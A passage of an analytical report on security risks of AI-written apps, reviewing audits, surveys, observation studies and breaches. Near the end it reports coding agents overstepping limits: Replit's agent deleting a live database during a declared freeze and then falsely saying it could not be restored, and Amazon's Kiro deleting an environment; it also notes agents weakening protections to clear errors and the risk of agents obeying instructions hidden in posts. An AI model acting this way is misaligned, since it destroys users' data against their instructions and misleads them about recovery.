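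The models will also change while the researchers are still analysing the results. The researchers could rerun the participants' opening prompts on each new model, without recruiting anyone again, to see whether the developers' prompts still lead to safer first versions. They couldn't rerun the later messages, because those respond to what the old model built.

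## Audits of published applications and code repositories

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can study existing software. Several teams have audited published apps or analysed the records of thousands of code changes. Their data come from real projects, and some of the builders were probably like the salon owner, but the researchers often know little about who the builders were.

### An audit of 200 live apps

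Deng and colleagues did the most detailed of these audits. They started from their collection of 9,041 AI-written open-source apps. The median app has 8,254 lines, and just over eight days passed between its first and last commits. They then randomly picked 200 of the 984 web apps that had a working public address.

The researchers ran two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, over the code of each app, each with two different sets of security instructions. The four audits per app produced 11,150 reports of flaws, many of them duplicates. Merging the duplicates and dropping flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether a visitor's input could reach the faulty code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then checked each remaining flaw separately and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

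Of the distinct flaws that the auditing agents reported, 44% were false alarms. A non-developer who ran the same audits would get these mixed in with the real problems, although an agent also did most of the sorting in this study. The agents don't seem to have missed much. Two security researchers who had no part in designing the method audited 20 of the apps without seeing the agents' results, and found no flaws that the agents had missed. The agents also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice app.

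Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and half of those had six or more. Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities Critical or High (18.5% Critical, 47.3% High) and 9.4% Low.

Broken access control was the most common flaw, with 339 instances in 64% of the apps. More than three-quarters of these were in the back end, as in the salon's app. Injection flaws affected 54% of the apps and login failures 51.5%. The injection figure is surprising because Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in the 15 apps it had agents build. The injection category here is broader, though, and real projects go through many rounds of changes, which give an agent more chances to introduce flaws.

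Apps of up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 flaws and those of more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4, but the smaller apps had almost four times as many flaws per line.

### Would a skilled builder have caught them?

Two of the researchers also read the code, the commit that introduced each flaw and any nearby comments, and worked out how the flaw got in. They sorted the causes into eight types and three classes.

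| Class | What happened | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (160, or 13.5%) | The agent applied a protection in one place but not in others | 110 |
| | The agent left a security task for later and never returned to it | 50 |
| Objective (274, or 23.1%) | The agent designed part of the app as a demo | 174 |
| | The agent fixed an error by weakening a protection | 100 |
| Knowledge (752, or 63.4%) | The request didn't mention a necessary security rule, and the agent didn't follow it | 658 |
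| | The agent left a security step to the user | 72 |
| | The agent relied on something that doesn't exist, such as an invented function | 13 |
| | The instructions themselves were insecure | 9 |

In a typical memory flaw, the agent added a check that rejects requests without a valid key. It applied the check to a new group of server addresses but not to 11 older ones, which anyone could still use. A skilled builder could easily miss this even while reading every diff, because the diff would show a correct new check and omit the old addresses, which hadn't changed. To catch the flaw, the builder would have to ask what else needs the check, or send an old address a request without a key. Someone who wrote the original code might think of that, but a developer supervising an agent may never have read that code.

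Reading the code helps much more with objective flaws. One app had access tokens that let it act on its users' accounts with another service, and it stored them in the browser after passing them through a function called "encrypt". The function only applied Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, and a comment marked it as being for a demo. An experienced developer who read the function would almost certainly object, although one who skimmed the code might find its name reassuring. The salon owner would have no sign that anything was wrong.

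The knowledge class is the largest and the hardest to judge. In one example, the app inserted a response from elsewhere into the page without neutralising any code in it, which left the app open to cross-site scripting. Professional web developers generally know the rule against this, and static analysis is good at spotting violations. But people who know how to program don't always follow the rule. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, most of the working apps that freelancers wrote without AI had the same flaw. A missing permission check would be harder to spot.

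Partial knowledge can also cause trouble. In one project, an instruction file told the agent to protect an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character by a fixed amount, so that the key would be safe to publish with the code. Whoever wrote the file knew that keys need protecting but not how to protect them, and the agent followed the instruction.

Deng and colleagues inferred all these causes from the code and its history, without asking the builders. Their "knowledge" category covers both what the user didn't know and what the agent failed to apply, so the 63.4% isn't the share of flaws that better-informed users would have prevented.

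### Who built the 200 apps?

Deng and colleagues didn't record who built the 200 apps, which could include work by senior engineers, students and salon owners in unknown proportions. They also had no comparable group of hand-written apps. They list OWASP's figures alongside their own (for broken access control, 3.74% of applications against 64% here) but warn against comparing the two directly because the data and detection methods differ so much.

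The 91.0% figure therefore measures the practice of letting AI write nearly all of an app and then publishing it, but it doesn't directly measure the difference in expected harm between builders who can judge the code and those who can't.

The audit found a similarly high share of apps with flaws among Claude Code and Lovable projects. Professionals probably make up more of Claude Code's users than of Lovable's, so a large effect of skill might have shown up as a difference between the two. But the two groups of users overlap, and the share of apps with a flaw is a crude measure when nearly every app has one. The average number of flaws per app for each tool would be more informative.

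The other hint is that 18 of the 200 apps had no flaws. If flaws fell on apps at random, at the average rate for apps of each size, only about three would have none. So something other than size and luck probably sets the clean apps apart. Their builders may have been more careful or more skilled, or the apps may have had little to attack because they had no logins and no stored data. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by looking up the GitHub accounts behind the 200 apps and comparing each account's history with the number of flaws in its app, allowing for what the app does.

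### More flagged flaws when the agent writes everything

Baumann and colleagues compared ways of working rather than apps. They ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on the projects in their SWE-chat dataset (first released in April 2026 and expanded since) immediately before and after each commit. They counted any warning that appeared only after the commit, in a file the commit had changed, as a newly introduced vulnerability.

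| Mode | Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Introduced per 1,000 lines | Fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | The person wrote all of it | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Collaborative | The agent wrote some, but less than 99% | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Vibe coding | The agent wrote at least 99% | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

People still used an agent in human-only sessions, for example to explain code or find a bug. Vibe-coded commits introduced almost four times as many flagged flaws per line as human-only commits, and about three times as many as collaborative commits.

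The people in this dataset are open-source developers, so most of them can presumably program. The result therefore suggests that being able to program doesn't protect people much if they let the agent write all the code. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, partly because of what static analysis counts.

A third of the new warnings came from one rule about GitHub Actions, the automated jobs that GitHub runs on a project. The rule flags projects that use someone else's job by a label that its owner could later attach to different code. That is a real risk, but it concerns how a project is set up rather than what the app does. If developers often ask agents to do this kind of setup, part of the gap between the modes comes from the type of work. Another 13% of the warnings came from one rule about file paths in JavaScript. Semgrep's warnings are also unconfirmed, whereas Deng and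 colleagues attacked the live sites. They found 0.41 flaws per 1,000 lines overall, which is close to the 0.47 here, but the two figures count different things, partly because Semgrep will have missed most broken access control.

The line counts are another problem. The rate across all three modes together was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. Vibe-coded commits must therefore have contained at most about 6% of the lines, even allowing for rounding, although they came from 41% of the sessions. The other commits must have been much larger, and people don't type that much more than agents do. A likely explanation is that some of these commits brought in whole libraries or automatically generated files, which add many lines and few warnings. If so, the human-only rate is too low, and the gap between human and vibe-coded work is smaller than fourfold. Counting only the lines that a person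 or an agent wrote in the session would settle this.

People may also choose to vibe code riskier things, such as a new web service, and write small corrections themselves. Baumann and colleagues studied 589 users, 78% of whom contributed more than one session. Comparing each person's vibe-coded commits with their other commits would at least remove differences in skill between people. Comparing the drop-off from other commits to vibe-coded ones for more and less experienced users would come close to measuring how their risks differ. Baumann and colleagues report neither comparison.

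### Pull requests from more and less active developers

Each pull request to an open-source project belongs to an account with a public history. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, used that history to measure experience. They studied 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people had made with coding agents. They divided each person's total commits by the age of the account, then split the group at the median.

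Pull requests from the less experienced half contained 2.15 times as many commits and changed 1.47 times as many files. They received 4.52 times as many review comments, stayed open 5.16 times as long, and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. The difference in acceptance held for 10 of the 11 kinds of change. For instance, maintainers accepted 93% of documentation changes from the more experienced half and 75% of those from the less experienced half.

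Asdaque and colleagues conclude that novices may lack the expertise to check and adjust AI-written code until it satisfies reviewers. They read the 15 most-commented feature requests from the less experienced group. In one, the project's automated tests timed out and the contributor kept committing new time limits, probably because they couldn't reproduce the test conditions on their own machine. Some of the extra commits therefore came from repeated repairs, not from a bigger first attempt.

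The measure of experience is rough. It records how active someone is on GitHub, as the researchers acknowledge, so a programmer who has spent 20 years on a bank's private code could count as inexperienced, while someone whose agent commits every few minutes could count as experienced.

The experienced group's higher acceptance rate could also reflect reputation as much as better code. Its routine maintenance changes received an average of 0.13 review comments each and took 0.61 days to merge, so reviewers said almost nothing about most of them. Very active accounts often belong to a project's own maintainers, whose changes colleagues may approve on trust. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found nearly the reverse in another set of open-source projects, where contributors who had little ownership of a project's code and used AI had their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core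 members. Ownership of one project isn't the same as general experience, so both findings could be true, but together they make speed of approval a poor measure of quality.

The study has no data on security, which neither acceptance nor comments measure. It does give decent evidence that less active developers' AI-assisted work needs more correction in projects where maintainers review it, but the salon owner has no maintainer to send her code back.

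### A company that doubled its output

Professional teams have reviewers, but agents can produce more code than they can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Output rose among developers at all levels of seniority, and most among managers, who had previously written little code.

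The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers replaced much of the lost human review, covering about 84% of pull requests by the end.

These figures quantify the volume problem in the earlier model. At 21.2 pull requests a month with 11% unreviewed, each developer merged or proposed about 2.3 changes a month that no other person had looked at. At 44.3 a month with 32% unreviewed, the number is about 14, six times as many. Whether this is dangerous depends on how good the AI reviewers are, which the study doesn't measure.

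The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

That is reasonable up to a point, but reverts are a poor way to find security flaws. Somebody has to notice the problem first, and a missing permission check causes no visible trouble. Someone who did notice it in the salon's app would sensibly add the missing condition rather than remove the bookings page, and that fix wouldn't count as a revert. A company could therefore release many such flaws, and even repair them, without changing its revert rate. The rate can also fall while reverts increase, if pull requests increase faster. Heavy AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and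 1.8 times as many pull requests. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and long-term maintainability.

This evidence comes from one company, which encouraged AI use and paid for it without limits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and gives a milder picture. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it.

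### Apps that anyone can open

RedAccess, an Israeli security company, looked for private data on pages that anyone can open without logging in. It found 380,000 publicly accessible assets that people had made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify.

Accounts of the results differ. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that about 5,000 of the assets contained sensitive corporate data. An article RedAccess contributed to The Hacker News (2026) says that about 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data, and TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* gives the same breakdown. PPC Land, citing WIRED, describes the 5,000 as apps with essentially no security controls, close to 2,000 of which appeared to expose private data. The lower figure of about 2,000 is safer to use. It is 40% of the 5,000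 but only about 0.5% of everything RedAccess found.

Some of the exposed data was very sensitive. Axios independently confirmed several cases, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and full customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. RedAccess also described exposed conversations with patients at a children's long-term care facility. TechTarget reported that some of the apps made anyone who opened their address an administrator.

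The 0.5% is not comparable to the 91.0% from the audit of live apps. RedAccess counted only data that was visible without any attack, so the salon's app, which had a working login but lacked a permission check, would have passed. The scan also included a large number of pages with no private data.

The platforms disputed parts of the account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that public apps are expected to be accessible and that users can change the setting with one click. Wix, which owns Base44, said that RedAccess had withheld the addresses Wix needed to investigate, and that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. RedAccess sells software for monitoring this kind of activity, so it benefits if companies are alarmed.

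RedAccess says the builders are mostly capable employees without security training, such as a marketing manager making a campaign tracker. That is plausible, but a web address doesn't reveal who made the app, and engineers use these platforms too. The scan therefore can't show that non-developers make this mistake more often.

People can avoid this mistake, however, without knowing how to program. The researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting. The salon owner could check whether her app is public by opening its address in a browser where she isn't logged in.

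## Surveys and observation of how people check AI code

Auditors can find a missing permission check in a published app, but they usually can't tell whether the builder read the code, skimmed it or never opened it. Researchers have to ask builders or watch them work to learn that. Surveys reach many people, but respondents may overstate how careful they are. Observation is more reliable but takes much longer, so the observational studies are small.

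### The same questions for three levels of skill

*From Prompting to Verification* gives the most direct comparison between people like the salon owner and people who program for a living. In early 2026, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The professional group is broad because academic coding experience counted. Three-quarters of the participants used ChatGPT, and the seven tools in the results include no app builder such as Lovable, so the non-developers may have worked differently from the salon owner.

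Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's median rating for some of these statements. The effect size, epsilon-squared, is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that group membership explains, so 0.045 means about 4.5%.

| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI code is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.000 |
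| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.000 |
| I run AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.000 |
| I test or review AI code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.015 |
| I trust AI code even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.000 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.045 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't follow the AI's code | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.068 |
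| I let the AI write nearly everything with little intervention | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.079 |

All three groups rated the quality of AI code similarly. The typical participant in each group agreed that it is sometimes clean and well structured, and that it is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. The groups differed more in what they do when something breaks, but those effects were also small. The largest effect in the survey, 0.110, was for the statement that vibe coding lets people build software they couldn't have built otherwise.

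Respondents also reported how often they check AI code before using it. About 45% of professionals said always, and about 45% of novices said often. Non-developers tended to report checking less often, and only their group included people who said they never check. The significance test implies an effect size of about 0.04, close to the one for prompting again after an error.

This difference is hard to reconcile with the two statements about checking in the table, which all three groups answered in much the same way. People may mean different things by "checking". A professional who says they always check may read the diff, while the salon owner could honestly say the same because she makes a test booking after each change.

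### What goes with more checking

Fawzy and colleagues then tried to work out why professionals check more. They used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. The factors were the participant's group, how long they had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they did it, and how many hours a week they coded without it.

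Only the hours of coding without vibe coding clearly predicted checking. Participants reported these hours in six bands, and each step up multiplied the odds of a higher answer about checking by 1.15 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). The five steps from the lowest band to the highest therefore roughly double the odds (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). Hours of vibe coding made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.02).

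Once the model included these habits, being a professional no longer had a significant effect. Fawzy and colleagues conclude that accumulated coding practice matters more than the category someone belongs to. The data support only a weaker conclusion. The estimated odds for professionals were still 1.40 times those for non-developers, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.34, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the effect of independent coding. Coding by hand is also much of what makes someone a professional. About half of the professionals coded by hand for 11 or more hours a week, while 46.3% of the non-developers never did. Holding hand coding constant therefore removes much of the difference between the groups.

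If the result for vibe coding hours holds up, building one app after another this way won't by itself make the salon owner check more. It may also be bad news for professionals who stop writing code themselves. But the survey compared different people at one moment, so it can't show how anyone's habits change.

### The perception-action gap

Fawzy and colleagues call the overall pattern a "perception-action gap". People at every level know in general that AI code can be fragile and misleading, but the ability to evaluate, debug and verify it still depends on experience. In their view, vibe coding is only "partially democratising" because it lets more people make software without giving them the ability to judge it.

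They present this as a hypothesis because they measured what people report doing, not what they do. Professionals may have been reluctant to admit bad habits, for instance, and prompting again after an error may be an efficient way to fix it. Many professionals who use agents also prompt again after errors.

A more serious problem is that the survey asked about perception only in general terms, and none of its statements about quality mentioned security. The salon owner could agree that AI code hides deeper problems without suspecting that her server might send one customer another customer's booking. Better debugging skills wouldn't help her much if she didn't perceive that specific risk. A survey that showed people the booking app and asked what might go wrong would probably find a larger difference in perception.

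The groups are also uncertain because participants classified themselves. Fawzy and colleagues asked about experience twice, about four weeks apart, and could match 96 people's answers. Of these people, 25 (26%) chose a different category the second time. Most changes were towards "novice", and only one person moved between non-developer and professional. These two groups are thus fairly distinct, but some people in each probably belong in the middle. Such mixing usually makes differences between groups look smaller than they are.

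The survey also gives some evidence on the argument that non-developers mostly make harmless things. Hobby or creative use was most common among non-developers (64.8%, against 35.2% of professionals), and 16.7% of them vibe coded production software for work, compared with 33.3% of professionals. But 31.5% of non-developers had made web or mobile apps, and the survey didn't ask whose data those apps held.

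### Professionals in 2025

The title of a 2025 study by Huang, Reyna and colleagues, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, is reassuring about experts. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience work with agents for 45 minutes each on tasks they chose. They also analysed survey answers from 99 experienced developers.

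Nine of the 13, all working within their own expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three were doing unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested the results sceptically. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar project.

One of the three who didn't review the code changes, a developer with five years' experience, was building a login system. The developer tested it through its pages, as the salon owner would, but unlike her reviewed the agent's plan first, rejected some of the outside packages it proposed, and never had it carry out more than six steps at a time. These precautions could prevent many mistakes, but relying on testing the pages is a poor way to check a login system.

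Years of experience don't explain who read the code. The three people who didn't necessarily read it had worked professionally for five, six and nine years, while two of the nine who reviewed everything had worked for only three years. Familiarity with the task fits the pattern better, which supports the earlier objection that expertise in one kind of programming may not protect people in another. With only 13 people, this is weak evidence.

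The survey found plenty of caution. Respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time on average, and 65 of the 99 described their own expertise as critical to using agents well. Eight showed the restraint expected of experienced developers by considering agents unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work. Nobody considered agents suitable for such work, but most respondents didn't bring it up.

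For their survey, Huang and colleagues emailed people active in AI-related GitHub projects because they wanted respondents who were likely to be keen on AI. Only 6% replied. Enthusiasts might check less because they trust the tools, or more because they know how the tools fail. The 13 developers also knew that researchers were watching them, and people tend to be more careful when watched.

The study is best read as a description of how developers worked in 2025. Eight of the 13 observed developers had the agent take fewer than two steps per prompt on average, and none averaged more than five, so they often had little to read at a time. Willison stopped reviewing every line the following spring, when he could give agents much larger jobs.

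### How much professionals say they read in 2026

More recent surveys suggest that about half of professionals check AI code consistently. For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar surveyed 1,149 professional developers in October 2025. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents, about half of whom were software developers, in August and September 2026.

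| Survey | Answers collected | Who answered | Share who say they check consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | October 2025 | 1,149 professional developers | 48% completely agree that they always check AI code before committing it |
| Fawzy and colleagues | February 2026 | 54 professionals who vibe code | About 45% always check it before using it |
| Wu and colleagues | August–September 2026 | 203 users of coding agents | 52% carefully review most or all of it |

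The three questions differ, so the similar percentages don't mean that habits stayed the same. Checking before a commit could mean running tests, and reviewing "most" of the code is an easier standard than always checking. The 48% also leaves out the 27% of Sonar's respondents who somewhat agreed, who may check nearly always or may just like to think they do. All the figures are probably too high, since few professionals want to admit to committing unchecked code.

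The growing amount of AI code makes thorough reading harder. In a survey of web developers, the share of code that AI generated rose from 28% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, according to *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (2026). A developer whose output stayed the same would have nearly twice as much AI code to read, and many developers' output has grown. Wu and colleagues surveyed agent users, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. For other checks, 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

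Distrust doesn't seem to make people check AI code. Fawzy and colleagues report that only 33% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey trusted its accuracy. Sonar reports that 96% don't fully trust it to work correctly and that 48% always check it. The 96% includes everyone who didn't completely agree that the code works correctly, and Sonar sells tools that check code, so it has reason to emphasize the gap between the two figures.

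Sonar's respondents also worried less the longer they had worked. Among those with up to ten years' experience, 66% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, compared with 48% of those with at least 20 years. Sonar suggests that senior developers may choose their uses of AI more carefully or trust themselves to catch the mistakes. Their confidence could be justified by expertise, or it could be the overconfidence that several of the experiments found. Sonar doesn't compare how often junior and senior developers check AI code, so its survey can't show which explanation is right.

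Employers' rules suggest much more checking than these answers do. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that 57% of organizations require manual review of all AI-generated code. But people don't always follow such rules, and a review can be brief. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) looked at pull requests in which agents had changed build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program. Reviewers often accepted them with just "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). A careful reviewer who found no problems might write the same thing, so this is only weak evidence that people aren't reading the code.

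### Watching engineers work on insecure code

For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Thirteen chose one of three tasks, and the other did all three. The tasks were to add a feature that updates a user's profile, set up a new project, or fix a file-upload function that mixed up different users' files. The task instructions didn't mention security.

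The researchers grouped the engineers by when they started work. Six "pre-AI" engineers started before AI tools were widespread, four "AI-era" engineers in 2022 or 2023, and five "AI-native" engineers in 2024 or later. One of the AI-native engineers did only the interview.

None of the 14 participants asked for security in a first prompt, even though they had just discussed it in an interview. (Elsewhere the paper says that 12 of the 14 left it out, so two may have included something.) Some had named common kinds of vulnerability and described good practice for permission checks only minutes earlier. Bappy and colleagues call this the "prompting gap" and argue that AI tools shift security from something developers think about while writing code to something they look for afterwards, if at all.

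Two engineers caught problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One, from the AI-era cohort, had about two years' experience and was working on the profile feature. The agent's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change someone else's profile by sending a different user ID. She noticed immediately that the code didn't check who was making the request. The salon's app had almost the same flaw.

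The other, a pre-AI engineer with three years' experience, finished fixing the upload function and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent mentioned the risk of denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with requests. He admitted he hadn't thought of these. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with results that still contained vulnerabilities.

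Bappy and colleagues conclude from this that cohort didn't reliably predict security performance. That fairly describes these 14 people, but the study couldn't have detected a difference between cohorts. With only two successes, even the most lopsided result, in which both came from one of the cohorts with four people coding, would happen by chance about 6.6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

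The cohorts also hardly separate experienced people from inexperienced ones. All 15 engineers had between one and five years' experience, and two members of the pre-AI cohort had only two years, less than some of the AI-era engineers. Nobody in the study had anything close to Willison's 25 years. The results suggest that a few extra years early in a career don't guarantee secure work, but they don't show what effect a much longer career has.

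The study setting may also have made the engineers less careful. One said he was satisfied with the agent's output for the study but wouldn't be in his job. The agent used an older model, and a stronger one might have included the missing check without anyone asking for it.

Some engineers had nevertheless worked out their own precautions. One took away his agent's permission to write files after it made changes he hadn't intended, and another wrote a file of rules for the agent before starting. Bappy and colleagues found no formal guidance or tool support for these precautions, so using them depended on each engineer's initiative.

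### Experienced and security-aware

These studies suggest that experienced developers and people who know the pitfalls are only partly the same group, although people often treat them as one. Years of work can make someone better at reading code and planning a project without teaching them much about attacks. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, too, programming experience was associated with slightly more secure apps, while security experience brought no measurable benefit.

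Security knowledge isn't enough either unless people apply it at the right moment. Engineers who could explain permission checks in an interview didn't ask for one a few minutes later. Similarly, most of Mousavi's participants never mentioned security to Copilot.

Developers who know of the dangers may not be more cautious. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Among them, 70% often approved some type of agent action without close review, such as running a command or reading sensitive files, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association barely weakened when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents (the odds ratio fell from 3.02 to 2.76), which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how loosely they approve actions. Developers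 who work on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action with less scrutiny than others.

Those approvals cover what an agent does while it works, so they are weak evidence of how well the same people read the resulting code. Even so, they fit the normalization of deviance that Willison noticed in himself. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about approving several risky kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data. People's routine habits with the code may therefore be a better guide to their caution than their knowledge or fears.

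The common claim is hard to test with existing surveys because they group people by job, training or years of work, whereas the claim is about people who know what can go wrong. Even if experienced developers as a group are only slightly safer, those who know about missing permission checks and always look for them could be much safer. Researchers would need to measure that knowledge directly, for example by asking participants to list what could go wrong with a booking app, and then record whether they check for those problems while building one.

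Of the two engineers who caught something, one spotted the profile flaw, which required reading the code and knowing what was missing. The salon owner can't do that. The other asked whether any security concerns remained, and didn't need to know the answer in advance. The salon owner could ask her app builder the same question, though she would have to rely on its report that any problem was fixed.

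## Breaches and failures: who built the software and what went wrong

After a serious failure, someone usually works out what went wrong and who was responsible, which audits and surveys rarely do. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve a founder who wrote no code, an investor, and engineers at Amazon and Lovable. Most were caused by a setting, a permission or bad advice, which a colleague who read only the changed code could easily have missed. In some, the link to AI-written code is weaker than the headlines suggested.

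### Databases left open

In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Replit, found that he could retrieve the whole user table, including about 500 email addresses, from Linkable, a site made with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. He and a colleague then checked the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and found the same kind of fault in 170. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, lists names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys among the exposed data. The title gives the flaw's number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

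The cause was missing or faulty row-level security rules in the databases. Supabase, the hosted database behind these apps, relies on those rules for protection and issues a key for public use, which the site sent to every browser. Palmer at first blamed that key, and a developer who had learned only that keys don't belong in the front end could easily have made the same mistake.

Palmer didn't establish who had built the 170 projects. He suspected that many Lovable users didn't fully understand the database rules, which is plausible, but Linkable doesn't fit that explanation. A Lovable employee was maintaining it as a paid product when Palmer tested it again in late May, two months after he had reported the problem. The rules now seemed to restrict signed-in users, but visitors could still read and add records without signing in, and Palmer added one marked as paid. He doesn't say whether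 the employee could program.

A reviewer who read the database rules carefully could have caught both faults, but one who read only the code for the pages would have seen ordinary requests for data. In April an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same weakness, extracted people's debts and home addresses, and posted about it. Both finders were demonstrating the problem, but the harm is hard to establish because an owner gets no obvious sign when a stranger reads an open database, and others may have read the data before them.

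The official record of the flaw, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), is labeled "disputed" because Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Palmer worked for a competitor, so he had a reason to blame Lovable, but the company's position would make the salon owner responsible for rules she has probably never heard of.

Ten months later the same missing protection exposed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that anyone could read and change its whole database. It held 1.5 million access tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, as well as 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. The ability to change posts was perhaps worse than the ability to read them, because agents reading the posts might follow instructions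 that an attacker had hidden there. Wiz doesn't report that any attacker exploited the flaw.

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site. He isn't much like the salon owner, though. He said he had a vision for the technical architecture, and Neowin identifies him as chief executive of Octane AI, a technology company. It is unclear whether he could have reviewed the code. Moltbook therefore clearly fits the strict sense of vibe coding, but it is doubtful whether it fits the sense that refers to non-programmers building software.

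Wiz contacted Schlicht's team late on 31 January 2026, and the repairs took four rounds over about three hours. The first round closed the tables that held tokens and owners' email addresses. Wiz then found that strangers could still change posts. After that was fixed, it found more open tables, including one with 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up early for a new product. Deng and colleagues saw the same pattern in agents, which often added a protection in one place and not in others. An experienced developer might have checked every table after hearing about one, but the Wiz researchers also found the open tables a few at a time.

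Wiz traced the whole problem to one database setting. If that setting was in Supabase's control panel and not in the project's files, no diff would have shown it, and a reviewer would have had to ask what protected the data. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly did ask, and he found the fault independently of Wiz.

### Agents with permission to delete

Jason Lemkin invests in online software companies and founded SaaStr, a community for people who start them. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI agent, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including its records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

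When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and "destroyed all production data". Fortune and Tom's Hardware both reported that the agent had "admitted" its actions, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text and may not describe the real cause. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to return an app and its database to an earlier state. Lemkin tried this and got his data back, according to Vanlightly, though some retellings leave this out and make the loss sound permanent.

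Outlets also describe Lemkin's background differently. Fortune calls him a software engineer in its first sentence and a tech entrepreneur in the next, while others call him an investor or founder. He clearly knows the software business, but that doesn't mean he could judge a database command. Someone collecting incidents by headline could count him as either an expert or a non-developer.

Code review wouldn't have helped, because the agent ran a command directly on live data and there was no proposed change to review. The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and the agent could still delete data. An experienced developer would normally have the agent work on a copy of the data, without access to the live database, and would look for a backup before believing that none existed. The advantage of experience here is in choosing a safe setup, which could have prevented the whole incident.

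Professionals can get this wrong too. Engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services, let its coding agent Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a tool that customers use to calculate their costs was disrupted for 13 hours.

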